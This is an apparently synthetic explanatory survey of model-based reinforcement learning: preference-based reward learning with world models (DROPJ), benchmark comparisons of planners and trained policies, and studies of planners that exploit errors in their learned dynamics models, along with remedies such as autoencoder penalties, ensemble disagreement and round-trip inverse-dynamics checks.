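Drawing a consistent curve is hard, and later work mostly asks people which of two clips they prefer. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) takes the clips from the planner's own search. The planner uses CEM, so its early batches contain poor, varied plans and its later batches contain plans that the current reward model scores highly. A person comparing plans from different batches sees a range of behaviour and can correct the reward model where it has started to favour something bad. The clips need no extra computation because the planner generates them anyway.

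In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) used comparisons to learn what counts as good flying. Experienced pilots recognise good handling but can't always explain it. No pilots took part, because collecting their judgements would have been expensive. The comparisons came from formulas the researchers wrote, much as in ReQueST. The reward model was a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that a person can read, and a reinforcement-learning agent trained on it to follow another jet, chase one, or approach a runway. Trees proved competitive with neural networks.

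### DROPJ and the reasons behind a preference

Kazantzidis and colleagues returned to car racing with a real user. The agent earns 10 points for driving onto a new patch of road and loses 1 for touching the grass or kerb, but these points are only used for evaluation. The agent has to learn from the user what good driving is.

To train the world model, the researchers recorded 600 episodes of their own driving, which was mostly safe but included some deliberate mistakes. The user then drove inside the world model with the arrow keys for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, occasionally going onto the grass on purpose. A program drew pairs of 20-step clips from these drives, and the user judged them.

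For each pair of clips, the user first says whether each clip is safe, and chooses the better one only if both are safe. The answers become a label $\mu$ between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if only the first clip is safe, 0.75 if both are safe and the user prefers the first, 0.5 if both are unsafe or equally good, 0.25 if both are safe and the user prefers the second, and 0 if only the second is safe. Kazantzidis and colleagues call the safety answer a *justification*, since it records why the user rejected a clip.

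To learn from these labels, the reward model adds up its predicted rewards over each clip. With totals $R_1$ and $R_2$, the probability it assigns to a preference for the first clip is

$$p=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}},$$

and training minimises

$$-\mu\ln p-(1-\mu)\ln(1-p),$$

summed over all pairs.

Kazantzidis and colleagues compared DROPJ with a version of ReQueST that used a real person's labels, and with three intermediate methods. The table shows how much feedback each method needed to reach its best model. All five used the same type of planner.

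| Method | Source of the clips | What the user provides | Answers | Answering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Optimisation | A label for each step | 3,675 | 102 min |
| DROS | User drives in the world model | A label for each step | 2,205 | 61 min |
| DROP | User drives in the world model | The better clip | 500 | 59 min |
| DROPe | User drives in the world model | The better clip, or a tie | 500 | 62 min |
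| DROPJ | User drives in the world model | Safety of each clip, then a preference | 500 | 66 min |

ReQueST's answering time doesn't include the wait for clips to be generated. Each 50-step clip took more than three minutes to generate, so the 75 clips used for its best model took about four hours. The user's own driving took five minutes and produced more varied clips. The resulting agent also covered more road than ReQueST's, though the difference was just short of significance at the 5% level ($p=0.06$), and it went onto the grass about as often.

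The safety questions added only four to seven minutes to the answering time. With these questions, DROPJ's car spent significantly less time on the grass than DROP's ($p=0.004$) or DROPe's ($p=0.02$). It slowed down for bends where the others sometimes cut across the grass or spun out, but it covered less road than DROPe's car ($p=0.006$). Plain preferences had no obvious effect on safety compared with labels for each step.

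For comparison, a policy trained on the game's true reward without a world model scored about 2,800 points and spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. Kazantzidis and colleagues report zero unsafe steps in training for their own methods, but they count only the agent's steps. Their recordings include a person deliberately going onto the grass, which would have counted in the apple-arena study.

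### What "Theorem 1" shows

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, the DROPJ paper, contains a theorem that reward models trained with safety justifications "prioritise safe behaviour over other performance objectives". The proof is about the strength of the training signal. When the reward model is undecided, with $p=0.5$, the gradient with respect to the difference between the two totals has size $|0.5-\mu|$. This is 0.5 for a safety label of 1 and 0.25 for an ordinary label of 0.75, so the gradient from a safety label is twice as large.

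The labels also differ in how far they pull. The loss for a single pair is lowest when $p=\mu$, which means

$$R_1-R_2=\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

The optimal difference between the two totals is 1.1 for a label of 0.75 and 3.9 for a label of 0.98. A label of 1 has no finite optimum, so training keeps pushing the totals apart. This would explain why very small changes to a weight had visible effects in a harder version of the game, which added potholes and other cars. When Kazantzidis and colleagues lowered the weights for potholes and collisions from 1 to 0.98 and left the weight for grass at 1, the car almost never touched the grass but hit more obstacles.

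A stronger training signal doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. Ordinary labels can outnumber the safety labels, and neither kind helps in situations that no clip shows. When both clips are unsafe, the label is 0.5, which gives the reward model no direct information that brushing the kerb is better than driving deep into the grass. The planner may have to make that choice, because it considers only 15 candidate plans and all of them may leave the road. The evidence that DROPJ drives more safely comes from the experiments, and the theorem explains at most part of the improvement.

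The weights can also interact in ways the proof doesn't cover. Lowering the weight for collisions increased the number of potholes the car hit, because other cars knocked it into them.

### Weaker models, new colours and wrong answers

To test DROPJ under worse conditions, Kazantzidis and colleagues retrained the world model on 25 recorded episodes instead of 600, then on 10, and collected new imagined drives and feedback each time. With 25 episodes, the world model could barely reproduce a bend, but DROPJ lost little in score or safety, while DROPe lost more. With 10 episodes, the car could manage only trivial driving. In this game, a planner that looks 15 steps ahead and replans every four steps can evidently drive adequately with a crude model, as long as the model predicts whether the car is about to leave the road.

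Changes to the game after training had mixed effects. DROPJ could still drive the track in reverse and drive on a wider road. On a road barely wide enough for the car, it tried to stay off the grass even if it had to stop. It coped when either the grass or the road changed colour, but performance dropped sharply when both did, probably because the reward model had learned to treat grey as safe and green as dangerous. A user would have had no reason to suspect this from the clips, which all showed a grey road and green grass.

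Wrong answers mattered most when they concerned safety. When the researchers randomly changed 60% of the answers for pairs of safe clips, DROPJ's score fell somewhat and its time on the grass stayed near its minimum, while DROP and DROPe got much worse. This is because a wrong preference between safe clips can move the label $\mu$ only between 0.25 and 0.75. When they changed answers for pairs with at least one unsafe clip, DROPJ held up somewhat until about 10% were wrong, but beyond 15% all the methods collapsed.

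A second person judged the same 600 pairs, which gives an estimate of how often people make such mistakes. Where both people gave an answer, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. An agent trained on the second person's answers scored about 2,086 points and stayed off the grass. These results suggest that DROPJ can comfortably tolerate the mistakes people make. However, both labellers skipped 172 of the 600 pairs, often because the world model had produced something unrecognisable or the situation was ambiguous, so the 2% describes the clearer cases. Both people also knew the rules well, and whether the car is on the grass is an easier safety question than most.

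To catch oversights, Kazantzidis and colleagues trained several reward models on answers they knew to be correct and flagged any new answer that differed too much from the models' joint prediction. This caught clear mistakes in a preliminary test. The method requires an error-free set of answers, and it would not detect a misunderstanding in that set.

### What studies of this kind can establish

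These experiments show that a planner can use a reward taught by people and that a modest amount of teaching is enough for a simple task. Ten hours of sketches or about an hour of comparisons produced agents that did most of what their designers wanted. These times exclude the recordings for the dynamics model, which took 160 hours in the apple arena.

These studies don't show how the effort of teaching grows as tasks get harder. Apples, edges, grass and potholes are all visible in a single image, and anyone can recognise them. Teaching a robot to load a dishwasher might take many more comparisons, and the studies don't show how many, or whether people would agree on the answers. They also show little about how much the results depend on the teacher, because one contractor drew each batch of sketches in one study and the other had only two labellers.

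The tests are also too short to support strong claims about safety. Kazantzidis and colleagues ran each model for ten episodes. An agent that stays off the grass in ten independent episodes could still have up to a 26% chance of touching it in any one episode, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the chance is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 episodes in a row without touching the grass. That many episodes are easy to run in a game, but the result would apply only to that game.

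None of the three studies isolates the effect of planning. ReQueST, its baselines, DROPJ and the four methods in DROPJ's table all act by planning. The trained policies in the other comparisons learned from a different reward and had no dynamics model. To find out whether the planner made the agents safer, someone would have to train a policy inside the same dynamics model, on the same human-taught reward, and compare its accident count with the planner's.

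## Benchmark comparisons between planners and trained policies

Benchmarks make it easier to isolate the effect of planning because every agent can learn from the same simulator or game score. On hard control tasks, the strongest planners in these experiments also use a trained policy, and planners without one can fail completely, even with a perfect dynamics model.

### From PETS to TD-MPC2

PETS, a planner that Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, chose actions without a policy. It used the cross-entropy method (CEM) to search over action sequences, an ensemble of neural networks to predict their outcomes, and a reward function supplied by its designers to score them. On the simulated half-cheetah, it needed one-eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a leading algorithm that trains a policy without a dynamics model. PlaNet then showed that a planner could work from images, but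 Dreamer soon outperformed it by training a policy inside a similar world model. After five million steps, Dreamer averaged 823 points across 20 visual control tasks, while PlaNet averaged 332. Part of this gap is probably due to Dreamer's value function, which let it account for more distant rewards than PlaNet could.

TD-MPC2 went back to planning but kept both the value function and a policy. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) tested it on 104 simulated control tasks against SAC, the original TD-MPC, and DreamerV3 (a later version of Dreamer). It did better overall in all four groups of tasks, with the same settings throughout. The largest gaps were on the hardest tasks. In one, where a robot arm has to pick up any of 74 household objects, TD-MPC2 succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the other agents failed to learn the task in the same number of steps. On ten tasks with camera images as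 input, it was only about as good as the best agents that act with a policy.

These results compare whole agents, which differ in much more than whether they plan. Unlike TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations, and it has about four times as many parameters. TD-MPC2 also relies on its policy, which supplies 24 of the 512 candidate plans in each round of the search. The policy also affects how the plans are scored, through the value function, which matters a lot because the planning horizon is only three steps.

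### Switching off the search

Researchers can isolate the effect of planning by taking one trained agent and choosing its actions either with the search or directly with the policy network. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with TD-MPC2 on three simulated running tasks. For a simple two-legged walker, the policy did about as well as the planner. For a humanoid and for a dog controlled by 38 numbers at each step, the policy improved little during training, while the planner performed well.

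Part of this gap came from how TD-MPC2 trains its policy. The policy learns to choose actions that the value function rates highly, rather than to copy the planner's better choices. A new agent, BMPC, trains its policy to imitate the planner. This policy performed much closer to the planner's level, and the planner also improved because it had better starting proposals and a better value function. So even where TD-MPC2's policy network does poorly, another policy might be able to do the task.

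Planning a few steps ahead also guarantees little protection from a bad value function. *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) proves that looking $H$ steps ahead reduces the effect of value errors to at most $\gamma^{H-1}$ times what it would be if the agent chose the action with the highest estimated value. For $H=3$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed reduction is only 2%. The actual reduction can be larger, but the planner can still perform poorly if the value function persistently overestimates.

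*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) reports the most detailed test of this kind, using MuZero. Earlier game-playing programs searched with the rules of the game built in, but MuZero learns its own dynamics, reward and value models (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*). It searches a tree of possible action sequences. A policy network guides which branches it tries, and the value function estimates the return beyond the end of each branch.

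MuZero can use this search to choose actions during training, to produce better training targets for its policy, and to choose actions in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues turned these uses on separately in eight tasks, including Go on a small board, two Atari games and three control problems, and kept each task's other settings the same. In the table, an untrained policy scores 0 and the full agent scores 100.

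| Where the agent uses the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead to produce training targets) | 46.7 |
| Producing training targets | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions in the test | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. An agent that trained with search and then acted with its policy alone kept about 90% of the full agent's score. Search during the test made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing a two-part pendulum upright.

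Increasing the search in the test from the usual number of simulated branches per decision to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 points, possibly because of errors in the dynamics model. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced that model with the real simulator, more search typically added only about 2 points.

Hamrick and colleagues' most relevant result for an agent without a policy came when they replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action and ignores the policy's suggestions. Scores fell sharply, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the agent did much worse than the policy did without search. The value function had learned from situations that the policy leads to, so it was unreliable for actions that the policy rarely takes. An exhaustive search tries those actions too and picks the ones that the value function overrates.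 The researchers expect the same problem whenever rewards are rare and a planner, such as random shooting, relies on a learned value without a policy to guide it.

### Planning with no policy at all

Those agents all had a policy while they trained. Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating model-based planning and planner amortization for continuous control*, also tested planners with neither a policy nor a value function. They simulated a four-legged "ant" with 8 joints and a humanoid robot, the OP3, with 20. Each had to walk forward, walk backward and move into a series of target poses.

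The planners knew the true reward function, predicted 30 steps ahead and considered 2,000 candidate plans. Some started from random actions and others from a *proposal*, a network trained to copy the actions of an agent that had already mastered the task. The proposal received the robot's joint positions and movements but no information about the goal, so it encoded only how the robot usually moves. The learned dynamics model was also trained on that agent's data.

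The table shows the average reward for each arrangement. Byravan and colleagues tried two search methods with many settings, and each planner entry is the better method's best result.

| Task | Successful agent | Random start, true dynamics | Random start, learned dynamics | Proposal without planning | Proposal and learned dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward | about 1,580 | 780 | 280 | 615 | 1,222 |
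| Ant, backward | about 1,580 | 771 | 244 | 693 | 1,097 |
| Ant, target poses | about 650 | 400 | 411 | 56 | 420 |
| OP3, forward | about 480 | 13 | 9 | 277 | 338 |
| OP3, backward | about 570 | 11 | 3 | 318 | 473 |
| OP3, target poses | about 730 | 11 | 19 | 36 | 170 |

From a random start with learned dynamics, the planner earned 18% of the successful agent's reward on forward walking with the ant and 2% with the OP3. Using the true dynamics helped with the ant but not the OP3, so the OP3 result was due to the search failing to find good plans, not to errors in the model. Byravan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because an OP3 attempt ends when the robot falls, which makes planning harder. With the proposal, the planner reached 70% of the successful agent's reward on the forward task.

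In this experiment, the policy-free planner therefore lost most of the performance on a complicated body, even though it didn't have to learn the reward. A learned value function might have helped by estimating rewards beyond the 30 steps, but the breadth-first results from MuZero suggest that it could also have introduced errors.

Byravan and colleagues also trained agents from scratch, choosing half the actions by planning and half with a policy. On the target-pose tasks, these agents did significantly better than a well-tuned algorithm that learned a policy without a model. Without the planner, the agents' policies did no better than that algorithm's until the researchers also trained them to copy the recorded actions. They could then drop the planner after training without losing performance. For ordinary walking, planning had only a small advantage.

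### New goals and new layouts

The comparisons so far mostly test an agent on the task it trained for, which favours trained policies. A planner's main advantage should appear when the task changes but the planner can keep its dynamics model.

Transferring a learned dynamics model between tasks has helped little on robots that are hard to control. Byravan and colleagues transferred one model from the OP3 humanoid's forward-walking task to its target-pose task, and another from target poses to backward walking. Neither transfer sped up learning much. Even reusing a model on the task it came from helped little, because the planner still had to find a good movement among a huge number of possibilities. Transferring the proposal, which generates candidate movements for the planner, slowed learning between these tasks, because a proposal trained only on walking forward generates the wrong movements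 for other tasks.

Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in Minipacman, a small version of the maze game Ms. Pacman, and tested them on new mazes. Planning with the learned model raised scores very slightly with up to 125 simulated branches, but scores fell sharply with more. Planning with the real simulator helped more, especially after training on few mazes, but the agents still scored well below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved.

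Planning does better in simpler navigation tasks. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal et al., 2025) compared a latent-space planner with policies that take the goal as an input, all trained on recordings without rewards. The planner performed better in unseen layouts and needed less data, while the policies benefited most from large amounts of good data. This is the strongest case for planning among these comparisons, because these policies can also accept a new goal without retraining.

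The two sets of results probably differ because the searches differ in size. An agent moving through a maze chooses a couple of numbers per step, so some random action sequences follow useful routes. A humanoid has to coordinate 20 joints, and almost no random action sequence keeps it walking.

Other studies show that planners can pursue new goals but don't compare them with trained policies. DINO-WM, for example, plans towards a new goal image with no task-specific training. In AdaJEPA, Wang and colleagues used one of DINO-WM's tests, in which an agent pushes blocks of different shapes. They trained a model on four shapes. On three new shapes, the planner's success rate dropped substantially, but it nearly doubled when the model adapted after each executed sequence of actions. In a maze, by contrast, the planner still did well without adaptation when the agent's mass was a fifth of its training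 value. The model saw three recent frames at a time, which might have been enough to infer the new dynamics.

TD-MPC2 shows how much retraining a new task may still need. Hansen and colleagues trained one agent on 70 tasks, then trained it for another 20,000 steps on each of ten new ones. It scored about twice as high as an agent trained from scratch. But the extra training updated the whole network, including the policy, the reward model and the value function, so the result doesn't show that changing the reward alone is enough.

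### Planning around an existing policy

In their main experiment, Crosby and colleagues used their planner to help π0.5, a policy network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, whenever it stopped making progress. On a standard set of ten simulated kitchen tasks, π0.5 succeeds 98% of the time. Changing the starting positions of the arm and the objects lowered its success rate to 72.6%, and adding the planner raised it to 81.5%.

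Each of the 3,000 trials ran twice, once with the planner and once without, from the same starting position and with the same random numbers. The two runs were identical until the planner first intervened, so any difference in the result came from its interventions.

The planner's interventions rescued 369 trials that π0.5 would have failed and ruined 102 that it would have completed. The monitor that triggers these interventions was fairly accurate, flagging 94% of the trials that π0.5 would have failed and 16% of those it would have completed. The planner rescued just under half of the flagged failures and ruined about three in ten of the flagged successes. With a wine bottle, for example, the dynamics model sometimes predicted a successful grasp when the real movement would knock the bottle over.

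A learned value function scores the plans, and the results depended heavily on it. It estimates how close π0.5 is to finishing the task, based on 200 recorded attempts per task, each labeled as a success or failure. On four of the tasks, the planner raised the success rate from 65.2% to 80.9%. When the researchers replaced the value function with another learned measure of progress but kept the same dynamics model and search, the success rate was only 67.8%, a gain of 2.6 points instead of 15.7.

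On the same four tasks, fine-tuning π0.5 on its own successful attempts reached 78.2%, nearly as good as adding the planner. Two algorithms that trained replacement policies from the recordings reached only 42.2% and 39.6%. The replacement policies lost abilities that π0.5 already had, and π0.5's recorded actions varied too little for them to learn better ones.

These results support adding a planner to a policy. They don't show how well the planner would work alone, because it starts its search from π0.5's proposed actions and looks for states from which π0.5 can finish. The planner also intervenes only briefly, so π0.5 still has to do most of the task.

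### Agents that plan on the web

Some agents that use websites plan in a similar way, but rely on a language model for nearly every step. In WebDreamer, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model proposes several actions, such as clicking a link or filling in a form. For each action, it describes in words how the page would probably change and judges whether this would bring the task closer to completion. The agent carries out the best-rated action and repeats the process on the new page. Predicting the results first is useful because an agent can't always undo an action on a real website, such as buying a ticket that may not be refundable.

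WebDreamer follows the loop of model predictive control, but it still uses a trained policy, because the language model that proposes its actions maps the current page and the user's request to an action. Without the prediction step, the language model could act on its first proposal. A fair test of planning therefore compares the same language model with and without that step. Even then, an improvement shows only that checking a policy's suggestions helps, as in Crosby and colleagues' experiment.

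Using one model for every role also makes errors harder to catch. Suppose the model has wrongly learned that a button saves a draft, when the button really sends the message. That one error may lead the model to propose the click, predict a saved draft and give the result a high score. Separate models for prediction and scoring might give conflicting results, although models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

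### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these benchmarks give the agent reliable information about what it should do. TD-MPC2 and MuZero learn reward models, but they train them on the true rewards from the simulator or game. Byravan and colleagues give the planner the reward function itself, and the goal-reaching tasks include a picture of the desired result. A high score in such a test shows that the agent can pursue a well-specified goal, but not how it would behave with a reward model trained on a few hundred human judgements.

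Unsafe events rarely show up in benchmark results. In the 104 tasks for TD-MPC2, every attempt has a fixed length, so a humanoid that falls can get up and continue. Suppose it earns 0.9 points per step over 1,000 steps, but in one attempt out of ten it falls and earns nothing for 100 steps. Its average score drops only from 900 to 891, although every fall would matter to a person standing next to the robot.

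Success rates may not reflect accidents during an attempt. Hansen and colleagues count an object-handling attempt as successful if the goal is met at the last step, so a robot that drops a cup and picks it up again gets full credit. Success rates over whole attempts also don't show bad plans that the agent abandoned in time, so Tian and colleagues tested single searches without replanning.

The scores also leave out computing time, because the simulator pauses until the planner or policy has chosen an action. Hansen and colleagues warn that misspecified rewards can have unintended results, and that giving a learned model unrestricted control of a robot could be catastrophic without further safety checks, but their benchmark scores measure neither risk.

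## Tests of planners that exploit errors in their models

To find out how often a search ends in a bad plan, Tian and colleagues ran a planner once on each problem. After every iteration, they executed its current plan in the simulator from the starting state.

A plan is called *genuine* if it reaches the goal, and *adversarial* if the model wrongly predicts that it will. The term *adversarial* comes from work on image classifiers. A program can adjust a picture until a classifier labels it a tabby cat with 99% confidence, even though a person sees only coloured blocks. A planner can similarly adjust its actions until a world model predicts success.

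### Plans that get worse during the search

In the Wall task, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. Tian and colleagues ran DINO-WM's standard CEM planner on 148 of these problems. Its plans reached the goal in 56% of them after 11 iterations, 39% after 30 (the planner's usual number), and 28% after 60.

The predicted cost, which is the latent distance between the predicted end state and the goal image, fell throughout. The true cost, which is the same distance measured from the image the simulator produced, began to rise after iteration 11.

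The search found a working plan at some iteration for 122 of the 148 problems, but by the end it had replaced 64 of those plans with ones that failed. Tian and colleagues call this fraction (64 of 122, or 52%) the planner's *adversarial rate*. On the 61 problems where they could compare the two plans, the failing plan always had the lower predicted cost.

This is the optimizer's curse within a single search. To see how much model error drove the selection, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from the same iteration. At iteration 10, the true difference in cost between two candidates was on average 85% of the predicted difference. At iteration 20 it was only 44%, so the search was by then choosing mostly on model error. A likely reason is that late candidates resemble one another, so their true costs differ little.

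They repeated the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The seven include both CEM and MPPI and all three of the world models tested, so the weakness isn't specific to one design. The lowest rates are hard to tell from chance, since one planner's 6% is 3 of 48 problems.

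The adversarial rate measures how often a search abandons a good plan, not how often the planner fails. A planner that never finds a working plan fails every time without ever abandoning one. The test also needs up to 30 executions per problem, all from the same starting state. This is easy in a simulator, but a real robot would have to carry out the failing plans too.

### What the model reveals about a bad plan

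Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores meant to detect adversarial plans before the planner carries them out, using only problems that CEM had solved at some point. They judged each score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen working one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than chance on both tasks. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be, but the plans did not lead to those states.

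The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.63 on Cube. Scores based on the size of the planned actions reached 0.63 on Wall, where many bad plans contained unusually large actions, but no more than 0.56 on Cube. None of these scores is good enough to use in deciding whether a robot should act.

A person inspecting the predicted images would have the same difficulty, because a predicted future that looks normal and ends at the goal shows no sign that the plan will fail.

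### The wrong labels behind the Wall failures

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored position labels it moves only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicts only half the true change in position, and the planner chooses actions that are too large. The agent on a line had a milder error of the same kind, and it also overshot when it carried out a whole plan without new observations.

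Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. Extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement, because on a set of 50 problems the same fine-tuning reached 84% with corrected labels and 42% with the original ones.

The Wall result matters even if a data bug caused it, because the model's validation loss was normal and so the usual check on a trained model did not reveal a problem. Planners also failed in tasks with other data, where the Wall labels can't be the cause. In Reacher, for example, CEM with LeWM failed on 47% of the problems it had previously solved.

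### What changes when the agent replans

With replanning, the same planner scores much higher on Wall, solving 88% of the problems by its second plan. Part of this improvement comes from a shorter search, because the standard procedure for Wall with replanning stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans start to get worse. Even so, the first plan solved only 54% of the problems. The 88% therefore includes many problems where the first plan failed, which is harmless in a room with walls but would not be on a platform without them.

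On Cube, replanning raised success only from 64% to 70%. Some failing plans dropped the cube far from its target, an error that may be hard to correct with one more plan.

Agrawal and colleagues reported a more favourable result for CEM. On 50 trajectories in PointMaze, a maze task, they used DINO-WM and subtracted the predicted cost from the true cost during the search. They found practically no gap for CEM, while the gap for a gradient planner kept growing. Tian and colleagues also tested CEM with DINO-WM on PointMaze, and it lost none of the 50 problems it had solved. Both studies therefore found CEM robust on PointMaze, but this robustness didn't extend to the Wall task.

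Gradient planners don't always exploit errors in their models either. *Dream-MPC* compares predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, using three training seeds and ten test episodes per seed, and reports small differences. It attributes this to the short planning horizon and replanning at every step. The comparison covers only one task, and an average difference can hide errors that cancel out.

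### An earlier case in a chemical reactor

Researchers had described the problem long before planners used large image encoders. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, called planning an adversarial attack on the agent's own dynamics model. Their first example was a simulated chemical reactor with three valves, two for the incoming streams and one for the output. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour.

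Researchers trained a network on recordings of conventional feedback controllers running a simulated reactor, then used gradients through the network to plan valve movements. The resulting plan switched the valves abruptly. The model predicted a good outcome, but when the researchers applied the plan to the simulated reactor, the pressure exceeded its limit. The conventional controllers never moved the valves like that, so the recordings contained little data that could have corrected the model.

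The next comparison was between two standard control tasks. In balancing a pole on a cart, the model was accurate after a few attempts, so the planner had few errors to exploit. In half-cheetah, which has more joints to control, the predicted reward rose far above the real one. The gap was larger with Adam, the gradient method, than with CEM.

Boney and colleagues also found that replanning can make exploitation worse. If each search starts from the previous plan (a warm start), the planner in effect continues one long search, with more iterations to find the model's errors. New observations correct the predicted position, but a warm start can carry the exploit into the next plan.

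### Keeping plans close to the training data

The simplest remedy is to clip every action to the range found in the training data, though a sequence of actions within that range can still be unlike the training data. On Wall, clipping raised CEM's success from 39% to 52% and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions were outside the range, and clipping left the adversarial rate at 16% and slightly lowered success. On Two-Room, it lowered success from 77% to 70%.

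Boney and colleagues' remedy judges states and actions together. They trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from recorded data. Let $x$ be a short window of states and actions. For Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$, the best possible denoiser is

$$g(x)=x+\sigma_n^2\,\nabla_x\log p(x),$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the noisy recordings. The correction $g(x)-x$ therefore points towards more familiar data and tends to be large for unusual windows. The planner subtracts a penalty for it from the predicted return:

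$$J_{\text{reg}}=J-\alpha\sum_t\lVert g(x_t)-x_t\rVert^2.$$

On half-cheetah, CEM's average return rose from 10,955 to 12,967 with the penalty. This gain is uncertain because the standard deviations were around 3,000, across three models and five episodes each. The penalty had a much clearer effect on Adam, which averaged 12,796 with it but failed completely without it, driving the simulator into unstable states.

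Planners may be able to exploit the autoencoder, although Boney and colleagues argue that they won't because it learns the gradient of the log density directly. The gradient is also zero at a low point of the density, such as midway between two clusters of recordings, so a small correction from the autoencoder doesn't prove that a plan is familiar. A strong penalty on unfamiliar plans also rules out behaviour better than the recordings.

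Crosby and colleagues' planner samples only variations that resemble the recorded actions. They say this reduces exploitation of the world model but does not eliminate it.

### Penalising disagreement between models

If the members of an ensemble disagree about where a plan leads, at least one of them must be wrong, so the planner can add the disagreement $D(A)$ to the predicted cost $\hat c(A)$:

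$$\hat c(A)+\beta D(A).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how cautious the planner is. Tian and colleagues tested this on Wall with the original predictor and four retrained ones. The success rate rose from 39% to 61%, more than with clipping but far less than with corrected labels.

The five predictors probably shared much of their error, since they were all trained on the same wrong positions. Disagreement between predictors can reveal a lack of data, but it does little to reveal an error that is consistent across the data. Measuring it also slows planning, because every predictor has to predict the outcome of every candidate plan.

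On half-cheetah, the gradient planner used the PETS ensemble as its model, and Adam still found actions that exploited errors left after averaging the ensemble's predictions.

### Training on the plans that fool the model

If a planner chooses actions that lead to states where the model is wrong, one response is to train the model on those states. Agrawal and colleagues ran their gradient planner on recorded start and goal states, executed each plan in the simulator, and added the true outcome to the training data. They then fine-tuned the model and repeated the process.

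It helped surprisingly little. Success stayed at 76% on Push-T and 80% on Wall, and rose from 68% to 88% in PointMaze, still below CEM's 92%. The gap between predicted and true cost didn't shrink, so missing data was apparently not the main cause of this planner's failures.

A second method worked much better. For each recorded transition, the training program shifts the latent state and the action slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error, then trains the model to predict the original outcome anyway:

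$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Bigl[\max_{\delta_z,\delta_a}\bigl\lVert f_\theta(z+\delta_z,\,a+\delta_a)-z'\bigr\rVert^2\Bigr].$$

Here $z'$ is the latent state that actually followed $z$ and $a$, and both shifts have a maximum size. This raised the gradient planner to 92% on Push-T, 96% on Wall and 98% on PointMaze, matching or exceeding CEM on all three tasks in about a tenth of the planning time.

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smoother predicted cost, with fewer poor local minima where gradient-based search can get stuck. The drawback is that the model learns to predict the same outcome for slightly different actions. Shifts that are too large will make it miss differences that matter, and they did lower performance in the tests. All of these success rates include replanning, so they don't measure how often a single search still ends in an adversarial plan.

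### Reading the actions back from the prediction

ACID (action consistency via inverse dynamics) checks whether a predicted future could have come from the planned actions. It uses an *inverse-dynamics* network, which takes two consecutive states and estimates the action that led from the first to the second. The planner runs this network on the predicted states and adds a penalty if the estimated actions differ from the planned ones.

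Tian and colleagues point out a difficulty with this. Their world models predict only one state per block of five actions, so many different blocks connect the same two states. Suppose the agent moves along a line and the planned block is (2, 0, 0, 0, 0). A network can infer the total movement of 2 from the start and end positions, but not when it happened, so its best prediction might be 0.4 for every action. The squared error is then 3.2, although nothing is wrong with the plan.

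Their version, the *round-trip check*, compares only the sum of the actions in each block. In the example, both sums are 2, so the penalty is zero. On Two-Room, the network's estimates of the sums explained 96% of the variation in the sums, while its estimates of single actions were no better than always guessing the mean.

If $g$ is the inverse-dynamics network, $s(a_t)$ the sum of the planned block $a_t$, and $H$ the number of blocks, the penalty is

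$$r(A)=\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\bigl\lVert g(\hat s_t,\hat s_{t+1})-s(a_t)\bigr\rVert^2.$$

The planner minimises $\hat c(A)+\lambda r(A)$, where $\lambda$ adjusts to the spread of the two terms among the current candidates. The check doesn't have to identify every bad plan. It only has to make the adversarial plan's penalty exceed the genuine plan's by more than the model's mistaken preference:

$$\lambda\bigl[r(A^{\text{adv}})-r(A^{\text{gen}})\bigr]>\hat c(A^{\text{gen}})-\hat c(A^{\text{adv}}).$$

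On Wall, the check raised CEM's success rate after all 30 iterations from 39% to 76%. Reading back single actions, as ACID does, gave 64%, and stopping CEM at its best iteration would give only 56%. The network trains in 4.5 minutes on Wall and 15 minutes on Cube, and adds 0.2% to planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube.

The table shows results without replanning for all thirteen combinations. MPPI's success rates come from a sampled plan, as in the standard version of that planner, while its adversarial rates come from the mean plan.

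| World model and task | Search | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
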